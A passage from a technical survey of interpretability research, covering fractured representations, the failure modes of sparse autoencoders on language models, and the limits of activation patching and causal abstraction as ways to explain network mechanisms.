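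If the hidden variables are unknown, the procedure checks instead whether past outputs help to forecast future inputs once past inputs are known. If they don't, a one-way module from inputs to outputs fits the data. This check is close to Granger's test and can mislead in the same way. In the barometer example, past storms don't help to forecast readings, and past readings don't help to forecast storms. A one-way module therefore fits the data in either direction, although in one of the models air pressure causes both the readings and the storms.

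The paper also proves that connecting the minimal predictors of two modules produces the minimal predictor of the whole. If a process has such modules, each of its causal states combines one state from each module. Minimality therefore preserves the modules, though a network could still store the states in coordinates that mix them. The method needs probabilities over long histories, excludes feedback and may find more than one valid division. The paper doesn't test it on trained networks.

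### The case that training fractures concepts

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training often produces *fractured entangled representations*. A representation is fractured if it implements one concept several times in unconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. For example, a network would have both faults if it counted bricks and apples with separate mechanisms and the kind of object affected the count.

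Their main evidence comes from networks that draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the image shows everything the network can do. Each neuron's activity across all positions can also be drawn as an image. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where users chose images they liked and the software produced mutated versions of the networks behind them. There was no target image, but one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

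Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in a standard layered form, then trained a second network of the same form, from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produced effectively identical images in different ways. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and the whole computation used only 24 distinct patterns. Changing one weight could alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They found the same contrast with two other images, and the trained networks were also disorganised when they used only ReLU neurons.

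Kumar and colleagues doubt that the trained network would look orderly if its activity were described along different axes, because many of its neurons have fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. These changes still broke up the trained network's skull, but they varied the evolved one in meaningful ways.

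Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is thinner. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They acknowledge that such failures can disappear in larger models but argue that the internal fracture might remain, which makes the hypothesis hard to test from behaviour alone.

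The skull example is more relevant to premise 1 than to premise 2. A fractured network stores the same regularity more than once, so it is further from the shortest description. The evolved network is more compact and also easier to interpret, as we would expect on the canonical view. Ordinary training couldn't reproduce the skull using the evolved network's original, sparser wiring. In this example, training failed to find a compact solution rather than compressing too much.

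Shai and colleagues respond only briefly, saying their results give reason for optimism about representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) interprets the hypothesis causally: two representations can match on all observed data and still imply different effects of interventions.

### What each result depends on

Kumar and colleagues attribute the fracture to training on a single fixed objective. Woolley and Stanley had already asked whether choosing an objective in advance has a hidden downside, in their 2011 paper *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*. But the factored transformers also trained on a single fixed objective, next-token prediction, so such an objective isn't enough to cause entanglement.

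The data may matter more. In the five-factor experiment, every factor varied independently and all combinations of symbols could occur. The skull network was trained on a single fixed image, with no examples of the mouth moving while the eyes stayed still, so nothing in its training penalised a mechanism that controlled both. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, kept choosing among variations, which probably favoured networks whose mutations changed one thing at a time.

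This explanation doesn't cover symmetry, which was visible in the skull image but not represented in the trained network until the output. The two skull networks also differed in several ways at once, including the search method and how their wiring developed. A cleaner test would use ordinary training on many skulls whose mouths and eyes vary independently. If the trained network still mixed the two, lack of variation in the data could not explain it.

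Text falls between these cases. Topic, tone and language vary, but they are often correlated, some combinations are rare, and much of what influences a writer never appears in the text. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most damage where training data are sparse. Ehrlich and colleagues' results suggest that hidden influences will cause some mixing even in a good predictor. Ehrlich and colleagues haven't yet tested pretrained language models, because their method requires knowing the correct beliefs in advance.

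## What sparse autoencoders recover and what they miss

When researchers don't know in advance which features a language model contains, they often look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as sums of a few learned directions from a large dictionary. An SAE may fail to find clean features because the model has mixed them, because the dictionary has the wrong shape for what the model stores, or because the SAE's training objective doesn't pick out the right features even when they are separate and have the expected shape. Only the first explanation would support premise 2, the claim that minimal representations entangle separate factors.

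### The objective and its assumptions

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard version. Given an activation vector $h$, the encoder computes a value for each dictionary entry, or latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$ in those amounts:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

Training minimises the average of

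$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \lVert d_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity and pushes most values $z_i$ to zero. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Some newer designs, such as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

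Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the layer's activations. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. But 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens.

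The sparse autoencoder objective suits a network whose features are single directions, present in non-negative amounts, with only a few active at once. It also relies on the network's own features giving the sparsest accurate reconstruction of its activations.

### A triangle of beliefs

Belief states don't fit this description. Suppose a network stores its belief about the three hidden states of Mess3 as

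$$h = \eta_1 v_1 + \eta_2 v_2 + \eta_3 v_3,$$

where the vectors $v_i$ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. All three probabilities are almost always above zero, so the coordinates a researcher would want are dense.

The three vectors sum to zero, so subtracting the same amount from every probability leaves $h$ unchanged. The sparsest exact code in these directions is therefore the three probabilities minus the smallest of them. After the letters A and B, a Mess3 observer's belief is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), and the code is (0.303, 0.541, 0). When all three states are equally likely, the code is (0, 0, 0). A researcher who knew about the triangle could work out the probabilities from these values, but one who inspected the latents separately would probably misread them.

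Adding latents reduces the penalty further. A belief split evenly between states 1 and 2 lies at a distance of 1/2 from the centre of the triangle. Reaching it along $v_1$ and $v_2$ takes half a unit of each, for a penalty of 1. A fourth latent pointing straight at it would reduce the penalty to 1/2, with one latent active instead of two. Adding a latent in any other direction that lacks one would also reduce the penalty for beliefs in that direction. The penalty can't fall below the length of $h$, and a dictionary gets close to that minimum everywhere only if its latents point in many directions. A wide dictionary will therefore tend to divide the triangle into regions with a latent for each, which is known as tiling.

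In this example, a linear probe could read all three probabilities exactly, so the network represents them separately. The problem is in the dictionary, whose structure doesn't suit a two-dimensional feature.

### Curved features

Language models appear to contain many features of this kind. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week form smooth curves or surfaces in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this geometry.

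In Bhalla and colleagues' terminology, a dictionary captures such a shape if a small fixed group of latents, no larger than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, can reconstruct every point on it. Otherwise the latents tile the shape, either with separate patches or with many overlapping ones. They trained five kinds of SAE at several widths and levels of sparsity, and none captured the shapes compactly. The reconstructions kept improving as they allowed more latents, well past the number of dimensions. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

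On this account, many complaints about SAEs have a common cause. Raising a single latent pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it, so steering is unreliable. Two training runs can divide the same curve among latents differently and so appear to disagree. To find which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues grouped them by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, which comparing the latents' directions failed to do. They regard the method as a workaround until someone designs dictionaries whose basic units are shapes.

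Not every circle in a model is necessarily a single curved feature. Shi and colleagues mention that the circle of months could instead come from a network compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a plane, which would make it a case of superposition.

### The search for belief states in Gemma

If several latents each cover part of one belief state, their directions should lie in a common low-dimensional subspace. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, used this idea to look for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google trained on ordinary text. The dictionary was a published SAE with 16,384 latents for layer 20 of the model.

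A clustering algorithm sorted the latents' directions into 512 groups in one run and 768 in a second, so that each group lay near a low-dimensional subspace. For each promising group, Levinson trained a small network to describe the group's contribution to the residual stream as a mixture of a few extreme points, or corners. A belief about three hidden states should need three corners. Levinson chose 13 groups, each with 4 to 26 latents, in which the error stopped falling sharply at three or four corners.

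Levinson had first tried the method on a small transformer trained on three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks running side by side. With the best settings, the method found a separate group of latents for each of the five sources. The groups predicted the correct beliefs with an average $R^2$ of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. In the best group, one latent was active near one corner of the Mess3 triangle and another near the opposite side, so the two covered different parts of a single belief. The method can find the right parts of a process, but it recovers some of the beliefs poorly.

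For Gemma, Levinson used a predictive test instead. If a group encodes a genuine mixture, the weights on the corners should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. Levinson ran the test once on contexts near the corners and once on contexts in the interior. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version, and two passed both. As a control, Levinson grouped the latents at random. Three of the random groups passed the geometric screening, but none passed either version of the predictive test.

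There were only three controls, with 17, 47 and 51 latents, so two were much larger than any of the real groups. The test may also be too easy to pass. In the tilings described above, each latent covers only part of the range, so a combination should predict better than any single latent, yet Levinson expects the best latent in a tiling to predict as well as the mixture. The mixture also has at least two free numbers, compared with one for each latent. Comparing the mixture with all the group's latents together would be fairer. Levinson accepts that the group with the clearest predictive advantage, which has 26 latents, may simply be combining several overlapping distinctions.

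Steering gave weaker evidence. Levinson pushed the residual stream toward a chosen corner, let Gemma continue the text and asked another language model whether the result matched a description of that corner. Eight of the 13 groups had corners clear enough to describe. Only one of those eight, with a score of 0.419, scored higher than the best random group, which scored 0.358.

The top-scoring group has six latents, and its corners seem to stand for first-person, second-person and third-person writing. The group also passed the predictive test near the corners, though not in the interior. But the judging model recognised the second-person corner only 7 per cent of the time, even in unsteered text, so the evidence mainly concerns the distinction between first and third person. Levinson had excluded shapes with two corners from the search because they can't be distinguished from an ordinary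 one-dimensional feature. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and proposes building datasets of natural text whose correct position in the triangle is known.

### When the right features do not minimise the loss

An SAE can also fail when every feature is one-dimensional and sparse. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and the word "short" as two perpendicular directions, each of length 1. A faithful dictionary activates both latents on "short", for a sparsity penalty of 2. The SAE could instead point the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions and turn the other latent off for that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). The "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on "short", and the examples that activate it most would not reveal this exception.

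This is called absorption. Shi and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma-2-2B, where the latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short". Removing the latent for "short" itself reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the units of its scores before they become probabilities), while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser ones.

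In feature splitting, one feature becomes several narrower latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. *Many Are My Names* (2026) cites measured averages of about 1.5 to 3 latents per feature. Some splits may reflect real distinctions in the network, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, reproduced excessive splitting in a simple simulation. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the data came from two round clusters, yet a dictionary of 1,000 latents built at random achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

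A dictionary with too few latents can blend features that occur together. Suppose one feature occurs in 20 per cent of inputs, a second accompanies it half the time, and a single latent must represent both. If the latent points along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.10. Turning it 32 degrees toward the second reduces the error to 0.038, so the latent with the lowest error is a blend of the two. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and in their 2025 experiments it grew stronger as the dictionary got narrower. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but tends to increase splitting and absorption, so there may be no width that avoids all three.

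The features in these examples are separate by construction, so the faults come from the training objective or the size of the dictionary. Finding the same faults in a dictionary trained on a real network is therefore not evidence that the network has mixed its features.

### Other sizes and other starting points

If latents are the network's basic units, they shouldn't break down into smaller ones. Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a dictionary for GPT-2. Shi and colleagues report that the second SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions with about four of its own latents active at a time. Many of the original latents therefore look like combinations of simpler ones. The test compared only directions, so it can't show whether GPT-2 itself uses the simpler pieces.

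The units may also depend on the random seed used in training. When Leask and colleagues trained two small dictionaries from different seeds, 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That is far closer than chance, but two directions with a similarity of 0.7 can still differ by about 45 degrees. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The other latents varied, but they lay within subspaces that reappeared. We would expect this if the data determined a subspace but not its axes.

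Agreement between runs can also be an artefact. One design had a reputation for stability because every run started from the same dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that this advantage disappeared when Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave each run its own starting point.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the usual scores depend on what an SAE learns. The first test used artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

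When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them and the other designs recovered almost none. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the features, but the other designs learned different directions that still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. This is the clearest evidence that the objective can cause an autoencoder to miss features, although TopK had no such advantage on real activations.

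For real models, Korznikov and colleagues built control dictionaries with random parts. One froze its decoder directions at random values, and another froze its encoder at random values. A third, the "soft-frozen" control, let the decoder directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or above. The dictionaries were scored on automated interpretability, a test in which one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which other texts will. The controls scored 0.87 and fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5. The table gives three other measures for one design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

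| Dictionary | Variance explained | Accuracy of a probe on the best latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test replaces, for example, some latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model changes its answer about the country but not about the language. The soft-frozen control matches full training on this test, while the frozen decoder does clearly worse.

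The soft-frozen control is only partly random. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction starts almost at right angles to any given feature, and turning 37 degrees toward that feature gives a cosine of 0.6 with it. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, was also free to learn. Automated interpretability scores depend on when latents are active, so the frozen-encoder control is more relevant to them. With the encoder frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7.

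High scores are thus weak evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general.

Makelov and colleagues used a more demanding test, based on a task whose mechanism had already been studied in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents in the parts of the model that handle the names and their order, then checked whether the output changed as it would for a different sentence. Dictionaries with frozen random decoders did much worse than dictionaries trained on this task, but about as well as dictionaries trained on general web text, the usual training data.

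### Description length as a guide to size

The reconstruction error and the number of active latents can't determine how large a dictionary should be, because more latents usually improve both. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations at a fixed accuracy. If $L_0$ latents out of $D$ are active and each value takes $B$ bits, the description takes at most about

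$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token, plus a fixed cost for the dictionary itself. For a typical GPT-2 dictionary, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376. At the other extreme is a dictionary with a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, of which one is active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its cost as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them, and their formula gives about 2,006. The intermediate dictionary is still the cheapest, although it reproduces only 93 per cent of the variance and the others are exact.

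The description-length criterion prevents some unnecessary splitting. Suppose two features each occur in 10 per cent of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The three-latent version always has fewer active latents on average, but if the features are independent, its description is longer (0.954 bits, compared with 0.938). If the features occur together in 8 per cent of inputs, its description is shorter (0.685 bits, compared with 0.938), and the split is worth making.

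Absorption is harder to prevent this way. Suppose a letter feature occurs in 10 per cent of inputs and a particular word starting with that letter occurs in 2 per cent. When each latent is coded separately, the faithful dictionary takes 0.610 bits and the absorbing one takes 0.544, so the criterion selects the wrong dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging latents in trees, so that a narrow latent needs to be described only when its broader parent is active. That reduces the faithful description to 0.541 bits. But the absorbing dictionary can also be described in 0.541 bits, by describing the letter latent only when the word latent is off, so the two dictionaries tie once the code makes full use of these relationships. The codes $(a, b)$ and $(a, a \oplus b)$ tie in the same way, and only an assumption about the format of the code can break the tie.

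### What the dictionary leaves out

Even large dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained. Shi and colleagues give a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance is

$$0.186 + 2.708\, D^{-0.317}.$$

This is about 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for a million. If the curve continued beyond the tested sizes, nearly 19 per cent would remain no matter how wide the dictionary became.

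Engels and colleagues could predict the size of an SAE's reconstruction error from the activation itself, with an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95, so the error isn't just noise. Contexts that were hard for small dictionaries to reconstruct were also hard for large ones. The error could come from a dense component, which a sparse dictionary can't represent well, or from many rare features, which barely affect the training objective. Neither explanation would mean that the network had mixed its features.

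The amount of variance a dictionary leaves out is a poor guide to how much the omission matters. A dictionary could explain 80 per cent of the variance and still entirely miss a belief state that accounted for 1 per cent. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that, in general, squared error doesn't directly measure whether a quantity can still be predicted from the reconstruction. Conversely, Braun and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary that used 593 latents on a direction with no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two.

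It is also unclear what would count as a complete dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) notes that Templeton and colleagues believed they were orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, but never defined such a set precisely. Using public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic steering results, but success depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context. This fragility doesn't help us choose between the three explanations, because any of them could produce it.

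### Whether the network itself is entangled

It is more informative to test whether directions fitted with labels succeed where an SAE fails. Makelov and colleagues did this for the sentences about Mary and John. They averaged GPT-2's activations over all sentences with a given name in a given role, and over all sentences with a given order of the names. Each activation was roughly the sum of an overall average and three vectors derived from these averages, one for each name and one for the order. When they swapped one of these vectors to change a name or the order, the output matched that of the correct replacement more than 80 per cent of the time. With SAEs trained on web text, they often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These properties were therefore separate enough in GPT-2's activations to edit, but the SAEs did not find that separation.

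Makelov and colleagues also traced one failure to the SAE training objective. At a point where GPT-2 represents both names, their SAEs learned latents for the name that occurs once but few for the repeated name, whose vectors are slightly shorter. When they shrank the longer vectors, latents for the repeated name began to appear.

Models trained on chess show a similar gap. In a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review, linear probes identified properties of the board with a score of 0.98, while the best SAE scored 0.48. An SAE trained on an untrained transformer scored 0.11, so the SAEs trained on the chess models had found real information about the board. But they found much less than the activations contained.

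These comparisons cover only properties that people could name in advance, and good probe scores alone don't show that the network can change one property without disturbing another. Shi and colleagues point out that if the network itself merges two correlated features, a latent that blends them is accurate, even though it looks the same as hedging. To tell the two apart, researchers need evidence about what the network does with each feature, which no score for the dictionary can provide.

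## What interventions on a network can establish

The most direct way to find out what a network does with a feature is to change the feature and see what happens. Premise 3 of the three-premise argument is that this kind of causal analysis fails on entangled representations. Researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like, so if the analysis does fail, a shortage of experiments can't be the reason.

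### Two inputs that are always equal

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It copies $x_1$ to a hidden unit $h$, outputs $h$ and ignores $x_2$. The two inputs are equal in all its data. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, uses a case like this to argue that a causal account can meet the formal requirements and still name the wrong cause.

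In the wrong account, $x_2$ sets $h$, which sets the output. This account gives the right values for $h$ and the output on both permitted inputs, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and correctly predicts what happens when a researcher sets $h$ by hand. The post's definition of causal abstraction covers interventions only on intermediate variables such as $h$, so the account qualifies as a causal abstraction even though changing $x_2$ alone would have no effect.

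A minimal summary of these inputs would merge them into a single bit, and nobody could tell from that bit alone which input it came from, though they could find out from the network. Given the input (1, 0), which is outside the training distribution, the network outputs 1, whereas the account predicts 0, so this single run is enough to reject the account.

One commenter suggested keeping the account but adding the condition $x_1 = x_2$. The post's author replied that the account would then make correct predictions but still not be a good explanation of the mechanism. Another commenter pointed out that for any account that fits a network on a finite set of inputs, someone can construct a second network that behaves identically on those inputs but violates the account on a new one. The author agreed that researchers need assumptions to rule out such cases and urged them to work out which assumptions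 would make their methods reasonable.

### Activation patching and causal abstraction

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activations on one input, the base, with the corresponding part from another input, the source. Researchers use it to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = a + b, \qquad h_2 = a - b.$$

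The network outputs 1 if $h_1$ exceeds 1.5 and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. The proposed algorithm stores $a$ in a variable $A$ and $b$ in a variable $B$, then outputs 1 if both are 1.

Let the base be $(a, b) = (1, 0)$ and the source $(0, 1)$. In the algorithm, replacing the base's value of $B$ with the source's gives $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, so the output changes from 0 to 1. If some part of the network plays the role of $B$, patching that part should have the same effect. But patching $h_2$ leaves the output unchanged because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching $h_1$ leaves the output unchanged because $h_1$ equals 1 on both inputs.

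Each neuron mixes the two inputs, but half the sum of the neurons' activations, $(h_1 + h_2)/2$, equals $a$, and half their difference, $(h_1 - h_2)/2$, equals $b$. Patching in these coordinates keeps $a = 1$ from the base and takes $b = 1$ from the source. Converting back gives $h = (2, 0)$, and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm requires.

In general, an invertible alignment map $\varphi$ converts the activations into new coordinates, and the researcher assigns some of these to each variable of the algorithm. The patched activations are

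$$\hat h = \varphi^{-1}\big((I - D_B)\,\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) + D_B\,\varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big),$$

where $D_B$ keeps the coordinates assigned to $B$ and sets the others to zero. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables always have the same effect as the corresponding patches.

Researchers measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base-source pairs for which the patched network and the algorithm give the same output. In the example, patching the coordinate for $b$ gives 100 per cent accuracy over all 16 pairs. Patching either neuron alone gives 75 per cent, the same as leaving the network unpatched, so a score means little without a baseline.

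*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds a suitable $\varphi$ by gradient descent while the network's own parameters stay fixed. The search found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another. The entailment variable consisted of separate representations of the words, while the equality variable couldn't be divided in this way. A perfect alignment therefore doesn't show that a variable is one of the network's basic units.

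A stricter definition of causal abstraction requires each variable in the algorithm to have its own separate group of neurons. No such grouping works in the example until the coordinates change. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a causal abstraction carries over when someone recodes the lower-level model invertibly. Mixing variables reversibly therefore can't destroy a causal account of a network, so premise 3 is false if it means that entanglement makes such an account impossible. In practice, the coordinates that undo the mixing are hard to find, and correlations are a poor guide to them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* found that sparse autoencoders and sparse probes did well on correlational measures of disentanglement, but these scores didn't predict whether steering a feature would change only the intended concept.

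### Patched states that never occur naturally

In the example with $a$ and $b$, every patched state also occurs naturally, because the network receives all four combinations of inputs. If $a$ and $b$ were always equal, patching $b$ alone would put the hidden neurons into a state that never occurs in normal use. An intervention that separates two such inputs, like the one that settles the equal-inputs puzzle, therefore shows how the network responds to an abnormal state, and this response may involve parts that play no role on ordinary inputs.

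In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) construct a small network in which this happens. Four activations feed into three ReLU units, and the network chooses class A if the units' total is positive and class B otherwise. A common steering method turns a B into an A by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations.

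The patch changes the decision as intended for both natural class-B states. For one, it raises the total from 0 to 0.5, but the entire 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural state of either class. For the other, it raises the total to 0.25 through a unit that is normally active for class A. A researcher who checked only the decisions would count two successes, though only one used an ordinary pathway.

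The same patch can have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, whose score depends partly on a separate context signal. With their weights, the unpatched network outputs C only when the signal is above 1.25. After the first patch, it outputs C when the signal is above 0.75. Any test that kept the signal below 0.75 would miss this change.

An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can have the intended effect by activating a different pathway. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search against this criticism by arguing that its explanations still allow prediction and control. That is a good defence if the aim is to control the network, but not if it is to learn how the network normally works.

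Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including steering with average differences, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search, move activations away from their natural distribution. This isn't always harmful, because later layers may ignore the direction of the change or respond only to the sign of a quantity whose size has changed. But Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones.

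As one safeguard, they suggest moving a patched state back to the nearest mixture of natural states from the intended class. In their small network, this removes the third unit's activity, and the patch no longer changes the decision. But the average of the two natural class-A states has a total of zero, so the network would classify it as B. A mixture of natural states can be unnatural, so this safeguard may reject a patch for the wrong reason.

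They also added a penalty to the alignment search to keep patched states close to natural states with the same variable values. On artificial data, this reduced their measure of departure from natural states from 0.043 to 0.024, while accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 97.7 per cent. The penalty also helped when they applied the alignment to classes left out of the search. It can't help with two inputs that are always equal, because they never differ in natural states.

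### How many explanations fit one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network computes the exclusive-or of two inputs and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

The first method looks for circuits, parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed. It found 85. The researchers then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

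The second method starts from an algorithm and looks for groups of neurons that match its variables under every interchange intervention. One of the two algorithms tested checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then requires both conditions. The other checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then accepts either. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings.

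The researchers have all of this network's weights and can compute the effect of changing any neuron. The ambiguity arises only when they replace this full description with a simpler one. Some of it probably comes from lenient tests, which a circuit passes if it gives the right answers on its own, even if the omitted parts also affect the answer in the full network. The paper recommends requiring a causal justification for leaving parts out. It also found that preferring simpler or sparser explanations still left more than one.

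Larger networks have many more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. When they trained networks of fixed size to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell as they added gates, up to about four. These results give some support to the canonical view that smaller representations are easier to interpret, since networks with less spare capacity had fewer competing explanations. But even the smallest networks typically had several. Fewer than 2 per cent of all trained networks had exactly one explanation under the second method, and none did under the first.

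These are toy networks, and it is unclear how the counts would change in a language model. However, the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

Redundancy is another source of ambiguity. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that large networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. Removing one may change nothing because another still produces the behaviour, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first played no part. Compression that removed the spare pathways would make this mistake less likely.

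### When the alignment map is unrestricted

Distributed alignment search originally allowed only rotations of the activations. A rotation may miss a variable that the network stores along a curve, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. But Sutter and colleagues prove, under some further assumptions, that if the map is unrestricted, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

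Two of those assumptions explain why. The first is that different inputs produce different activations in every layer. An unrestricted map can therefore identify the input from the activations and calculate the values the algorithm's variables should have. The second is that, for each possible output, every layer has some activations that would lead to it. The map can therefore convert any patched combination of variables back into activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm, whatever the network does. The remaining technical assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed and that the network has enough neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

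Nikolaou and colleagues proved that transformers almost certainly give every prompt a different vector, so the first assumption is plausible for them. It would fail for an exact minimal sufficient statistic, which merges all pasts with the same forecast. If a layer merged two inputs, no map from that layer could recover a variable that differed between them. Strict minimality would therefore rule out some of the false alignments that the theorem allows, contrary to what premise 3 leads us to expect.

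Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps to see whether such alignments arise in practice. In their first task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and must determine whether the vectors are equal within both pairs or within neither. With linear maps, the variables for the two equalities became hard to find in the third layer of a trained network. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

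The second task used the sentences about Mary and John, in which the model must supply the right name. The algorithm has one inner variable, the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised versions that couldn't do the task. The largest model began to succeed at about training step 3,000, but a complex map aligned it with the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including before training. Simpler maps became sufficient only as training went on, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance.

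Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for linear representation but say they can't justify the inference formally. The random network needed a much more complicated map, which suggests that training made the variable easier to read and edit. Researchers still have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

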